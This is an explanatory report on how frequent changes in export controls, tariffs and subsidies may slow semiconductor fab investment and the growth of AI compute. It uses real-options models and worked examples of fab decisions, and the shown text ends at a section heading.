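# Policy volatility, semiconductor supply chains and the growth of AI compute

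## How AI chips are made, how long new capacity takes, and what governments can change

AI models train and run on specialised chips, and a large data centre holds many thousands of them. The compute stock, meaning the total computing power of the AI chips in use, can grow only as fast as a few factories, called fabs, can make new ones. Fabs take years to build, but the rules around them have changed much faster. Since 2022 the United States, China, the Netherlands and other governments have repeatedly rewritten their export controls, tariffs and subsidies for chips. Can such frequent changes slow the growth of AI computing power, and if so, how?

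Policy volatility is usually said to slow the growth of AI compute by disrupting investment. A company that cannot tell which rules will apply when its fab opens may put off building, or may order machines too early or in the wrong numbers, and some years later there are fewer chips than there otherwise would have been. How plausible this is depends first on physical facts about the industry.

### From machine to data centre

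Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market for AI chips, owns no chip factories (fabs). Its engineers lay out the circuits with design software, most of which comes from three suppliers, and send the finished design to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms.

Inside the fab, machines build up the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimetres across. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns with light of very short wavelength. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Other toolmakers supply the equipment that etches, coats and inspects the wafer. *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) describes fabrication as hundreds of steps spread over several months, so even a fab with spare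 capacity needs months to fill a new order.

An AI processor needs fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and HBM in one unit. TSMC does most of this packaging and calls its version CoWoS. The finished units go into servers in data centres, many of which belong to the big cloud companies.

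Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how few firms stand at each stage. His yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single supplier scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 2.4 for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

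| Stage | Main suppliers | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms | 74% together | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
| Leading-edge processor fabrication | Mostly TSMC | 92% in Taiwan | no figure |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% for the largest | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| AI processors (design and sale) | Nvidia | 86% | no figure |
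| Cloud infrastructure | Three firms | 63% together | 1,410 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Taiwan's share of fabrication is based partly on research from 2021, before TSMC's expansion abroad, and the shares from market trackers change from quarter to quarter. Their order is more reliable than any single figure, and it matters most here because a rule that affects ASML or TSMC affects nearly every advanced AI chip, while a cloud company in trouble has rivals that can take over its customers.

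The stages also depend on each other. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, listed HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of each memory stack, among the products that need the company's 3-nanometre process. ("Nanometre" labels refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) Memory and processors therefore compete for some of the same fab space.

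### What new capacity costs and how long it takes

Salkić and colleagues put the cost of a single advanced fab at over $10 billion. TSMC's plans suggest a higher figure. The company announced a further $100 billion for Arizona in July 2026 on its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), which Wei said would probably build four or more additional fabs, packaging plants included. If it builds four, that is $25 billion each.

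Wei told analysts more than once in April that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to its planned output. That makes three to five years in total. A new generation of technology takes longer. For A14, the process TSMC plans to bring into volume production in 2028, he put development, construction and ramp-up together at five to seven years.

The most recent case looks quicker. Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that TSMC decided in October 2026 to build another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production to start in the first half of 2028. That is roughly 15 to 20 months from announcement to first output. TSMC already runs a cluster of fabs in Tainan, which probably helps, and a company can prepare land and reserve machines well before it tells investors. The 2028 date also marks only the start of volume production,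 and output will still have to ramp up. Two to five years is a fair range for the time between a decision to build and a useful quantity of chips.

Chipmakers also have to wait for EUV machines, which cost roughly €200 million each. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, ASML takes 22 weeks to build and test one and wants to cut that to 15 or 16. The lead time, from ordering a machine to being able to use it, would be well over a year for most new customers, because the same article describes ASML as nearly sold out for 2027, with substantial orders for 2028.

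ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026 and planned to add 30 per cent for 2027, which comes to about 85. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) mentions a possible further 30 per cent in 2028, or about 110 machines. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) reported that ASML still expected demand to exceed supply in both years and that customers were already keen to secure machines for 2030. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks because the company plans far ahead with its toolmakers. By October, he conceded that tool supply was tight but gave the same reassurance, according to the transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). A customer of TSMC's size may well get machines that a smaller one cannot.

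Nearly all the money at risk is invested in the plant, and a finished wafer is cheap by comparison. TSMC publishes no price list, but outside estimates put the price of a wafer made with its newest processes in the low tens of thousands of dollars.

Economists call an investment irreversible when the owner cannot recover the money by selling it. A fab fits this description fairly well, because its clean room cannot be moved and its machines have no use outside chipmaking. Export controls make resale harder still, for example by barring a firm from selling an EUV machine to a Chinese buyer. But a firm can reuse a misjudged fab to some extent. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work and shifting output among three generations of technology, and it plans to close two old fabs and use the space to support leading-edge production.

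It also matters how much of an announced investment is already committed, because chipmakers can still delay the rest. TSMC's announced total for Arizona is $265 billion, but when an analyst asked about the timetable, Wei said it "will depend on the market situation". Such an announcement is a plan to make a series of separate decisions. Chipmakers construct the building before they install most of the machines, and they can stop in between. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, the company was still installing tools in October, and production should begin in the third quarter of 2027.

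A fab can take years to become highly profitable. One analyst pointed out in April that some of the equipment TSMC installed for 3-nanometre production, which began in late 2022, will be fully depreciated by 2027, meaning that the company will have charged its whole cost against profits. Huang replied that margins on earlier generations were generally very high after that point. A fab decided on in late 2026 and opened in early 2028 would reach that point around 2033, after two more American presidential elections. The investor's returns could therefore depend partly on rules that have not been drafted yet.

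### Four kinds of policy

*Export controls and licences.* An export control bans certain sales abroad or requires a licence for them, which officials can grant, delay or refuse. The United States and the Netherlands restrict sales of EUV machines in this way. Akimitsu recounts that China began requiring licences to export gallium, a metal used in some chips, in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium.

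*Tariffs.* A tariff is a tax on imports, and it can fall on finished chips, on servers that contain them, or on the machines and materials a fab buys. How much it hurts depends on how large a part of the final cost the taxed item makes up. Akimitsu writes this as

∂ ln C / ∂ ln pᵢ = θᵢ

where C is the cost of the product, pᵢ the price of one input and θᵢ that input's share of the cost. If an input makes up 1 per cent of the cost, a 25 per cent price rise adds a quarter of one per cent. Gallium is an input of this sort, so a tax on it would barely register, while a ban could halt production once stocks ran out. AI chips are the opposite case. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that they account for 50 to 60 per cent of spending on AI data centres, and a 25 per cent tariff on them (an invented rate, for illustration) would add 12.5 to 15 per cent to the bill if suppliers passed it on in full.

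Governments can pay part of the cost of a fab through grants or tax credits. The American CHIPS and Science Act committed $52.7 billion, and the European Chips Act of 2023 aimed to mobilise up to €43 billion. For comparison, TSMC alone plans capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on fabs and machines, of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Subsidies mainly affect where a company builds. TSMC expects its fabs outside Taiwan to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the coming years, and a grant can offset some of that reduction.

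Governments sometimes set chip prices, tell producers which customers to serve first, or press them to make more or fewer chips. The best-known precedent is the 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan, which set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips.

### Strict rules, changing rules and unpredictable rules

People who say that "policy" holds back chip investment may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another. A little notation helps. Let r(t) stand for how strict a rule is at time t. Its *level* is simply r(t). Its *volatility* is how much and how often r(t) moves from one period to the next. *Uncertainty* concerns the future as the firm sees it today:

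Var[ r(t + h) | what the firm knows at t ]

that is, the spread of the outcomes it must reckon with h years ahead. For a fab, h runs from about two years to ten.

The Western ban on selling EUV machines to China is strict, but it has stayed in place for years, so ASML can plan its factory capacity around the lost sales. The United States has been less consistent on chip-design software. Deloitte notes that it tightened curbs and then eased them within 2024 and 2025. A proposed rule can also create uncertainty before it is adopted. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed the MATCH Act, which would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. ASML then expected China to provide 20 per cent of its sales for the year. According to a news report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki, finance chief Roger Dassen said, before any rule had changed, that the restrictions could pull total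 sales towards the low end of the company's forecast, though other customers might take up some of the machines.

The reverse is possible too. A tariff that rises by five points every January under a published timetable changes constantly and surprises nobody.

If chip sales to China fall after a ban, the drop reflects the effect of a strict rule. It isn't evidence that changeable rules deter investment, because a permanent ban might have had the same effect or a larger one. To attribute a change to volatility or uncertainty, a researcher has to show that firms acted differently than they would have under a steady rule of similar strictness, which is much harder than measuring a drop in sales.

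### The proposed chain from rule to chip

Put in order, the claim has four steps, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. **A rule becomes uncertain.** Officials change it, threaten to change it or leave its meaning open, and firms can no longer tell what will apply when a new plant is running. Counts of rule changes, indexes built from newspaper text and companies' own risk disclosures test this step.
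2. **Firms delay or distort their orders.** Some wait, because an investment they cannot undo is worth postponing until they know more (the option value of waiting). Others buy early to get ahead of a rule, and swings in orders can grow as they pass up the chain from customer to supplier (the bullwhip effect). Economic theory predicts when each should happen; statistical studies of investment, supply-chain records and trade data show whether it does.
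3. **Capacity falls short two to five years later.** The spending record of the industry and the histories of single fabs test this step. Both have to separate policy from the ordinary reasons for which chipmakers hold back, weak demand above all.
4. **Fewer AI chips reach data centres.** This follows only if the missing capacity was the part in shortest supply, and only data on chip output and forecasts of computing power can settle that.

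The evidence for the first step draws on the most documents but is the weakest. Salkić and colleagues used a language model to extract risks and opportunities from the public filings of five companies, including Intel and Texas Instruments, which produced 76,207 scored items. Trade restrictions were the dominant risk across the five, partly because the scoring formula gives extra weight to geopolitical risks. The sample doesn't include TSMC, ASML or any maker of HBM. Companies also list risks in their filings partly because the law requires it, and a firm that names export controls as a risk may still announce a new fab.

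Each of the later steps can fail independently. A rival may build the capacity that one firm postpones, or a firm may build on schedule but in a different country. Strong demand can also outweigh the whole effect. TSMC began 2026 with a capex plan of $52 billion to $56 billion and raised it in July to $60 billion to $64 billion. In both spring and summer, Wei attributed the spending to demand for AI. Executives have an incentive to emphasize demand on earnings calls, so his explanation does not rule out that TSMC would have spent more under steadier rules. But the queue at ASML discourages waiting, because a chipmaker that gives up its place for six months rejoins behind everyone who ordered in the meantime and may lose much more than six months.

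## Theory: when uncertain rules make chipmakers wait and when they make them hurry

Suppose a chipmaker can build a fab for $20 billion, and most of its likely customers are abroad. If officials grant an export licence, the fab's future profits are worth $30 billion in today's money. If they refuse, the company has to sell the chips elsewhere for less, and the fab is worth only $14 billion. The odds are even, the answer will come in a year, and the company discounts future money at 10 per cent a year. (All these figures are invented.) Building now is worth, on average,

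½ × 30 + ½ × 14 − 20 = $2 billion

By the rule that business schools usually teach, which is to invest whenever expected profits cover the cost, the company should build. But it could also wait for the answer and build only if the licence comes:

½ × (30 − 20) ÷ 1.1 ≈ $4.5 billion

Waiting is better by about $2.5 billion. Half the time it spares the company a $6 billion loss, which is worth $3 billion on average. The other half of the time it delays a $10 billion gain by a year, which costs about $0.45 billion on average. This result doesn't require the company to be risk-averse, because the calculation uses only averages.

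The example adapts one from Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). In that example, a small factory is worth a net $300 to its owner if she builds at once and $386 if she first waits a year to see whether the price of its product rises. Waiting has extra value only if the owner can't get her money back and can still invest later. If the chipmaker had to build now or never, it should build, since it would gain $2 billion instead of nothing.

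The decision would change if the chance of getting the licence rose to about 87 per cent. A shortage could also change it. Waiting would lose its advantage if a fab started now would earn an extra $2.5 billion, in today's money, that a fab started next year would miss. For a fab that opens three years after the decision, that equals about $3.4 billion of extra profit in the opening year, or roughly a sixth of what the fab cost.

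### How much more than its cost a fab must be worth

Chip policy rarely comes down to one decision on a known date. In the standard model, which Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel published in 1986 and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck turned into a textbook in 1994, the value of a project never stops moving and the firm can invest whenever it likes. The value V follows geometric Brownian motion, which is a random walk in percentage terms:

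dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here α is the average growth rate of the project's value and σ is its volatility, roughly the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. The term dt is a short interval of time, and dz is a random shock with mean zero and variance dt. If the project costs I and the firm can't recover that money, it should invest as soon as V reaches the investment threshold

V* = I × b / (b − 1)

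with

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )

Here r is the risk-free interest rate. The payout rate δ is the share of the project's value that a firm gives up each year by not owning the finished project. It equals the return investors require on such a project minus α. The number b is always above 1 and falls towards 1 as volatility rises, which raises the threshold.

Pindyck sets both r and δ at 4 per cent. At 20 per cent volatility, a project then has to be worth twice its cost before a company should commit, so the $20 billion fab would have to be worth $40 billion. The threshold rises to about $55 billion at 30 per cent volatility and about $75 billion at 40 per cent. Pindyck calls volatilities of 20 and 30 per cent conservative for many projects.

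These multiples are surprising, and they depend heavily on the payout rate. The table gives V* as a multiple of cost, with the interest rate still at 4 per cent.

| Payout rate | 20% volatility | 30% volatility | 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 8% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

If the payout rate were zero, the firm would never invest, because it would lose nothing by waiting. As the rate grows very large, the threshold falls to the cost and the business-school rule applies again. A leading-edge fab earns much of its money early, before newer technology overtakes it, and Pindyck notes that the payout rate can also represent rivals adding capacity. Both are reasons to place a fab in the lower rows during a boom, though this is a judgement, since the rate can't be read off a balance sheet.

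Policy also accounts for only part of σ. If demand and prices alone give a fab's value a volatility of 30 per cent, and unpredictable rules add an independent 10 per cent, the total is √(0.30² + 0.10²), or 31.6 per cent, because the variances of independent risks add. At a 4 per cent payout rate, this raises the threshold by about 5 per cent, from 2.76 to 2.91 times cost. A project whose value grows by 10 per cent a year would gain that much in about six months. Chipmakers already face large swings in demand, so moderate extra policy risk should delay them less than it would delay a water company.

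A higher threshold doesn't necessarily lower a company's share price, because the right to invest later becomes more valuable as the future becomes more uncertain. Pindyck gives the example of oil companies in the mid-1980s, which paid more than ever for drilling rights while cutting spending on developing fields. A sharp rise in a chipmaker's market value is therefore poor evidence that uncertainty hasn't affected its building plans.

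*Investment in High-Tech Industries* (Huisman, Kort and Plasmans, 2007) offers the closest comparison to chipmaking for testing the formula against real factories. It uses quarterly prices and costs for 1999 to 2006 from one of the five largest makers of liquid-crystal display panels. Like memory chip prices, panel prices fall steeply over time and swing through gluts and shortages. The company built five plants in those years, but under the standard model it should have refused three of them. The model failed because it assumes a random walk, in which past prices give no clue to what comes next, whereas panel prices followed a cycle. When Huisman and colleagues let prices and costs depend on their own recent past, all five decisions made sense. They fitted that richer model to the same years in which the company made the decisions, so its success is less impressive than it sounds. The simpler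 model's failure is still a reason not to take thresholds of two or three times cost literally. A company that knows where it stands in a cycle has less reason to wait than one that faces unpredictable price changes.

### Why possible bad news matters most

In the licence example, the prospect of refusal does nearly all the work. Ben Bernanke, later the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, explained why this is general. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that a firm should commit to an irreversible project now only if

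cost of delay > (probability that committing now proves a mistake) × (average size of the mistake)

The right-hand side does not depend on how good the good outcomes might be. The firm will get those gains whether it builds now or waits, because if it waits and the news is good, it will build then. The article was published in 1983, and economists call its result the bad news principle.

For the fab, the cost of delay is $0.45 billion and the expected loss from a mistake is ½ × 6, or $3 billion. The good outcome affects the cost of delay, since waiting postpones it, but the effect is weak. If only the good outcome improved, the fab with a licence would have to be worth $86 billion instead of $30 billion to make building now the better choice. Improving only the bad outcome, from $14 billion to a little over $19 billion, would have the same effect.

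Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, applied this principle to regulation. A rule that reduces profits only when they are above the level at which the firm would have built does not change the investment threshold, even though it makes the project worth less. A windfall tax of that sort would not delay a fab whose owner intends to build anyway. By the same logic, a threat to cut off a chipmaker's supply of machines, or its customers in an ordinary year, should delay construction far more than a threat to tax its best years.

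Bernanke's argument also requires that the firm learns something by waiting. He pictured an investor's belief about a project as an urn of white and black marbles. Each good result adds a white marble, each bad result adds a black one, and the share of white marbles is the estimated chance of success. With two white marbles out of four, one more result moves the estimate from 50 per cent to either 60 or 40. With twenty out of forty, it moves the estimate by about one point. Likewise, a chipmaker that has seen only a few rulings from a new licensing office can learn a lot from the next one. After dozens of consistent rulings, it has little left to learn and therefore less reason to wait.

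It follows, as Bernanke says explicitly, that uncertainty with no prospect of being reduced soon has no effect on the decision. By waiting a year, the owner of a new fab learns almost nothing about the rules of 2034, but can learn whether Congress passes a pending bill such as the MATCH Act or how officials will read a new licence rule. So a pending decision with a set date should delay more investment than the general knowledge that chip policy changes a lot. An index that counts rule changes cannot distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty.

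Uncertainty can also stop investment even when every available project looks profitable. In Bernanke's main example, a country that imports energy faces a new exporters' cartel that may or may not last. Its investors can buy energy-intensive or energy-saving machines, and either would be better than leaving the money idle. They may still buy neither for a while, because they could not undo the wrong choice. Similarly, a chipmaker might be choosing between two countries while a tariff is under discussion. A fab in either might be profitable, but the company might reasonably build neither until it knows which country the tariff will favour.

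### Rules that change in jumps

Demand for chips may change gradually, but a tax credit switches on or off. Dixit and Pindyck treat this kind of uncertainty separately in chapter 9 of their textbook, and *The effects of possible policy withdrawal on investment timing and investment size* (Nagy and Kort, 2018) summarises and extends their analysis. In any short interval dt, the government introduces a credit with probability λ₁dt if none is in force, and withdraws an existing one with probability λ₀dt. The firm has two demand thresholds. It doesn't invest below the lower one, and it invests above the higher one with or without the credit. Between them, it invests only while the credit is in force.

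Whether a firm's threshold rises or falls depends on which policy change it expects. If a credit becomes more likely to be introduced, the threshold rises for a firm that doesn't have one yet, because the same fab may be cheaper if the firm waits. Dixit and Pindyck found this effect to be large. A greater chance that the credit will be withdrawn lowers the threshold of a firm that has it now, though by less. Firms have less reason to hurry if they expect a withdrawn credit to return.

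The $20 billion fab can illustrate both effects. Suppose first that the fab is certain to be worth $22 billion and that the possible credit is 15 per cent, or $3 billion. If there is no prospect of a credit, the company gains $2 billion by building now and has no reason to wait. If there is a chance p that the government will introduce the credit within a year, waiting is worth (2 + 3p) ÷ 1.1 billion dollars. That exceeds $2 billion once p is above about 7 per cent, so even a bill that is unlikely to pass can delay a profitable project by a year.

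If the licence is uncertain again, with even odds of $30 billion and $14 billion, and the credit is already in force, building at once is worth $5 billion. Waiting is worth $5.9 billion if the credit is sure to last and $4.5 billion if it is sure to lapse. The company should therefore wait if it trusts the credit to survive, and build at once if it thinks the chance of losing it is greater than two in three, so in this case more doubt about the subsidy can make it build sooner.

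Dixit and Pindyck mischievously concluded that a government wanting investment soon should introduce a credit at once, then swear to remove it shortly and never bring it back. They added that firms might not believe this promise.

In a 1999 article, Kevin Hassett and Gilbert Metcalf compared two ways an uncertain tax credit might change. If the credit follows a random walk, more uncertainty delays investment in the usual way. If it jumps between a high and a low level, more uncertainty hastens investment, because firms hurry to build while the credit is high. The amount of uncertainty alone therefore doesn't determine whether firms wait or hurry, and regressions that use a single uncertainty index average over cases that may have opposite effects.

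Hurrying has a price. Nagy and Kort let the firm choose the size of its plant as well as the date. Without the credit, the best size is

Q = (1/2η) × (1 − k(r − μ)/X)

where X is the strength of demand on the day the firm invests, μ its growth rate, η measures how fast the price falls as output rises, and k is the cost of one unit of capacity. A firm that builds early builds when X is still low, so it builds small. In their model a greater risk of withdrawal always brings investment forward and always shrinks it. Their firm is a monopolist that builds once and can't expand, which is too strict for a company that can add a second phase next door. Still, a rush of new projects before a deadline may contain less capacity than the number of projects suggests.

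It also matters when the firm receives the money. An investment tax credit or a construction grant pays out when the company builds, so a later repeal doesn't take it back, but support spread over the life of a plant can be withdrawn after the plant is built. Nagy and Kort report that Chronopoulos and colleagues studied a premium on the price of each unit sold and found that a small risk of withdrawal hastens investment, while a large risk delays it because the firm would soon be operating without the premium. *Do not let policy termination harm growth or welfare* also describes the effect as ambiguous and ties it to how long the firm expects the premium to last. A tariff that protects domestic chipmakers resembles such a premium, and it may attract very little building if companies expect the next government to lift it. Pindyck makes a similar point about trade reform, which can reduce investment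 when firms doubt that the new tariffs will last.

Sometimes a firm knows that a policy will change but not how. Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, studied a firm that knows a tax reform is coming but doesn't know the new rate. Investment opportunities, which she calls projects, reach the firm at a steady pace, and it can store them for later. Each needs cash, and each extra unit of capacity in a single project costs more than the last. If a project's cost equals the square of its size, for instance, two units of capacity cost 4 in one project but only 2 when split between two. Stored projects therefore keep their value, and the firm can postpone building without greatly raising its later costs because it can spread the investment over them.

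Stokey proved that the best response to such a reform always includes a period in which the firm stops investing and accumulates projects and cash. The pause is short if little is at stake, and it starts late if the reform is far off. When the new rate takes effect, the firm invests in a burst, which is larger if the rate is lower. She mentions that a major tariff reform could have the same effect.

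A change that everyone foresees has nearly the opposite effect. In *Competitive equilibrium, investment runs, and renewable energy subsidies*, Maoz and Ruble (2025) modelled an industry of many small firms that all know a subsidy will fall once total capacity reaches a certain level. California's solar scheme worked like this, paying $2.50 per watt until the state had 70 megawatts and $2.20 after that. In the model, capacity grows gradually until, some way short of that level, many firms invest at once and bring the industry straight to it. Growth then resumes at a slower pace.

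Maoz and Ruble found that such a run happens even if the cut applies to old and new firms alike, so that entering early does not let a firm keep the subsidy. Higher costs will discourage later entrants, which makes it more profitable to be in the market already, and firms keep entering until that extra profit is gone. Greater uncertainty about the size of the cut makes the run smaller. The chip industry has few firms and long building times, so a run this sudden is unlikely among fabs. The model better fits packaging lines or orders for finished chips, which companies can arrange much faster.

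### Construction time and building in stages

The calculations so far assume that a company buys a fab all at once. But a fab takes two to five years to build and ramp up, and economists disagree about whether this lag gives chipmakers facing uncertain rules more reason to wait or to hurry.

In a 1987 model by Pindyck and Saman Majd, long construction times make firms more cautious. The firm can spend only a limited amount each year and may stop at any point. The longer construction takes, the more the project's value can change before completion, and the higher that value must be for the firm to start. In Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange's 1996 model, by contrast, uncertainty about demand can lead firms to invest sooner when there is a fixed delay between investment and revenue, according to Jeon and Nishihara (2025) in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*.

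Long lead times make a mistaken investment expensive, but they also make it expensive to be late, so uncertainty can lead a chipmaker to build sooner. Suppose chip prices may boom in 2030. A company that waits for the boom before breaking ground will have nothing to sell until about 2033. One that starts now will be ready, and if the outlook turns bad it can abandon the project and lose only part of the cost. More uncertainty makes both very good and very bad years more likely, but the option to abandon limits the losses from the bad ones.

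The argument applies only partly to policy. It works if the company can drop the project when a rule goes against it, and if the good outcome would be short-lived, as a shortage is. A twenty-year licence doesn't meet the second condition, because a company that starts a year after receiving it loses only one of the twenty years.

Policy can also make the building time itself unpredictable, for example when a machine needs an export licence or a site needs a permit. Jeon and Nishihara showed that this hastens investment, provided the average time stays the same. In their model the firm invests when demand reaches

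X* = [b / (b − 1)] × (r − μ) × I / D

where b plays the same role as before and D is the average of e^−(r−μ)τ, the factor that discounts revenue for a building time of τ years. Early revenue gains more from discounting than late revenue loses, so spreading the possible dates apart raises D and lowers X*.

Uncertainty about how long a fab takes has a tiny effect on the threshold at realistic values. If r − μ is 8 per cent, a fab that takes exactly three years has a D of 0.787. A fab that takes either one year or five, with equal probability, has a D of 0.797, which lowers the threshold by a little over 1 per cent. Increasing the time from exactly three years to exactly five raises the threshold by 17 per cent. The harm from slow permits and licences therefore comes almost entirely from the length of the delay rather than its unpredictability.

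Stages help more, because a chipmaker can stop between the building, called the shell, and the tools, which cost far more. Suppose the shell of the $20 billion fab costs $4 billion and the tools $16 billion, both in today's money, and the company has to commit to the tools only after it hears about the licence. If officials refuse, it would be paying $16 billion to finish a fab worth $14 billion, so it stops, having lost $4 billion instead of $6 billion. Starting now is then worth

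½ × 10 − ½ × 4 = $3 billion

Waiting is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from $2.5 billion to $1.5 billion. A shell also usually has some value, because the company may be able to use it for another product or finish it when the rules change. If that reduces the loss from a refusal to less than about $0.9 billion, starting at once is better.

An empty fab shell might therefore mean that a rule has deterred the company from continuing, or that the company started early so that it could decide about the tools later. The gap between building and tools at TSMC's second Arizona fab needs neither explanation, because installation takes months.

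The long wait for ASML's EUV machines weakens the case for building a fab in stages. A company has to order the machines long before it knows which rules will apply when they arrive. If it waits until the shell is ready to order them, it may have no machines to install. Being able to decide later is worth most when suppliers have spare capacity.

Once a firm is well into construction, rules have less influence on it. In Majd and Pindyck's model, the minimum project value that justifies continuing falls as the remaining cost shrinks, because the rest is already spent. Jeon and Nishihara cite work by Glancy and colleagues on American commercial buildings that fits the model well. Developers abandoned about a third of projects during planning but completed over 99 per cent of those that reached construction. Fabs differ from offices and warehouses, in part because a chipmaker has to buy lithography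 machines midway through the project. But the figures suggest that policy would mostly affect projects that never leave the planning stage, so a search for cancelled construction sites would miss most of its effect.

A firm can sometimes spend a little on information instead of waiting for it. In one of Pindyck's examples, an owner should pay for market research before deciding whether to build a factory, even though the project looks unprofitable on average. A chipmaker can do much the same by applying for its licence, or asking officials for a formal reading of a rule, before it commits to a site. It then has a reason to wait only if officials cannot or will not resolve some of the uncertainty in advance.

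### Rivals who might get there first

The results of Stokey's model depend on the project still being available if the firm waits. She says that if several investors could take up the same opportunity, they would race to be first and nobody would delay. Waiting can still be worthwhile when the risk of losing the project is moderate. In the licence example, waiting is worth $4.5 billion and building now is worth $2 billion, so the company should wait unless it thinks the chance of a rival taking its place within the year is above 56 per cent. If a shortage adds $1 billion to the value of building now, a 34 per cent chance is enough to justify building immediately.

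Firms hurry when they fear losing something that only one firm can have, such as a large customer's long-term order or a place in ASML's queue. Competition in general doesn't have this effect. Maoz discusses John Leahy's 1993 result that firms in an industry anyone can enter invest at the same threshold as a firm that ignores its competitors. New entrants make a project less valuable by holding prices down in good times, but under the bad news principle, good times don't affect the decision to wait.

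Leading-edge chipmaking has only a few large firms, so models of two rivals fit it better. *Real Options, Preemption, and the Dynamics of Industry Investments* models two companies that add capacity in large, expensive units. At first each tries to build before the other, and the first plant comes earlier than would be best for society. Once both have plants, they may collude tacitly, each postponing new capacity on the understanding that the other will too. Such collusion is always possible when market growth is very volatile or very fast.

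The HBM market has three suppliers and has grown very fast. If they were slow to expand, the reason could be uncertain rules, fear of a glut, or an unspoken preference for high prices, and outsiders couldn't tell which. The two-firm model implies that slow expansion while rules are changing is weak evidence that the rules caused it, though the model doesn't show that memory makers behave like its two firms.

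Customers who need chips badly can make building now more attractive by paying in advance. In the licence example, a cloud company might promise to cover $5.1 billion of the chipmaker's losses if the licence fails. That would raise the bad outcome from $14 billion to $19.1 billion and make building now as good as waiting. But the promise must be a real concession, because fairly priced insurance leaves the decision unchanged. Pindyck shows this with a factory owner who could hedge away all her price risk and would still gain by waiting. So if the chipmaker pays for the guarantee with equally large discounts in the good case, it gains nothing on average, and waiting is still worth $2.5 billion more than building.

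The customer has to give up about $2.5 billion in expected value, so it will prepay only if getting the chips a year earlier is worth that much to it, as it may well be in a severe shortage. The prepayment then moves the policy risk from the chipmaker to the customer, which may have bought the chips for data centres in several countries and so can bear a refused licence more easily. Apart from its effect on waiting, a prepayment also helps a smaller chipmaker that can't borrow enough to build.

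### Postponed capacity and lost capacity

A delay can matter for AI even if the industry catches up completely. A fab might make the processors for a million AI chips a year, each of which stays in use for five years. If the fab opens on time, it adds a million chips a year to the compute stock until its contribution levels off at five million. If it opens a year late, the stock is a million chips lower for five years, and then the gap closes. Annual output recovers as soon as the fab opens, but the compute stock takes five more years to recover.

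A burst of building like the one in Stokey's model would close the gap sooner, but chipmakers can't install more EUV machines than ASML ships. If many chipmakers paused together and ASML cut production, a later rush couldn't make up for the lost machines, because it would run into the same limit. If one chipmaker pauses while others queue, the machines go to a competitor, and world capacity is about what it would have been without the pause.

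Whether lasting uncertainty leaves an industry with less capacity in the long run is an open question in the theory. Pindyck's 1988 model, in which a firm adds capacity bit by bit, implies that the firm should hold less when demand is more volatile. He also describes a model by Giuseppe Bertola in which firms demand a higher return before they expand, yet on average hold more capital relative to what it earns. Firms can't get rid of plants when demand falls, and the excess capacity this leaves in bad times outweighs the effect of their caution in good times. In older models by Richard Hartman and Andrew Abel, uncertainty actually raises investment, but these models assume perfect competition and constant returns to scale, and leading-edge chipmaking has neither.

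Uncertainty can also affect the size of a plant. Pindyck found that if a firm can choose both when to build a single plant and how large to make it, uncertain demand makes it build later and larger. In Nagy and Kort's model, the risk of losing a subsidy makes it build earlier and smaller. Counting groundbreakings would therefore understate investment in the first case and overstate it in the second.

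Some losses persist because a decision is costly to reverse. Dixit showed in 1989 that when entering and leaving a market both cost money, firms do neither within a band of prices, so the effect of a shock can outlast the shock, which economists call hysteresis. A buyer that has redesigned its products around domestic chips during an export ban won't necessarily return when the ban ends, and a fab planned for that buyer may remain unbuilt.

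The firms in Stokey's model also catch up only because the reform settles the policy question for good. If a new question arises each time one is settled, a company may postpone good projects for years, and fab projects lose value in that time. A plan for a 3-nanometre fab is worth a great deal in 2026 but much less once competitors are selling chips from the next two generations. Stokey notes that her model could include this kind of obsolescence. Firms would then wait less often, because they would lose more by waiting, but a project delayed too long would no longer be available.

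## Statistical studies of policy uncertainty and business investment

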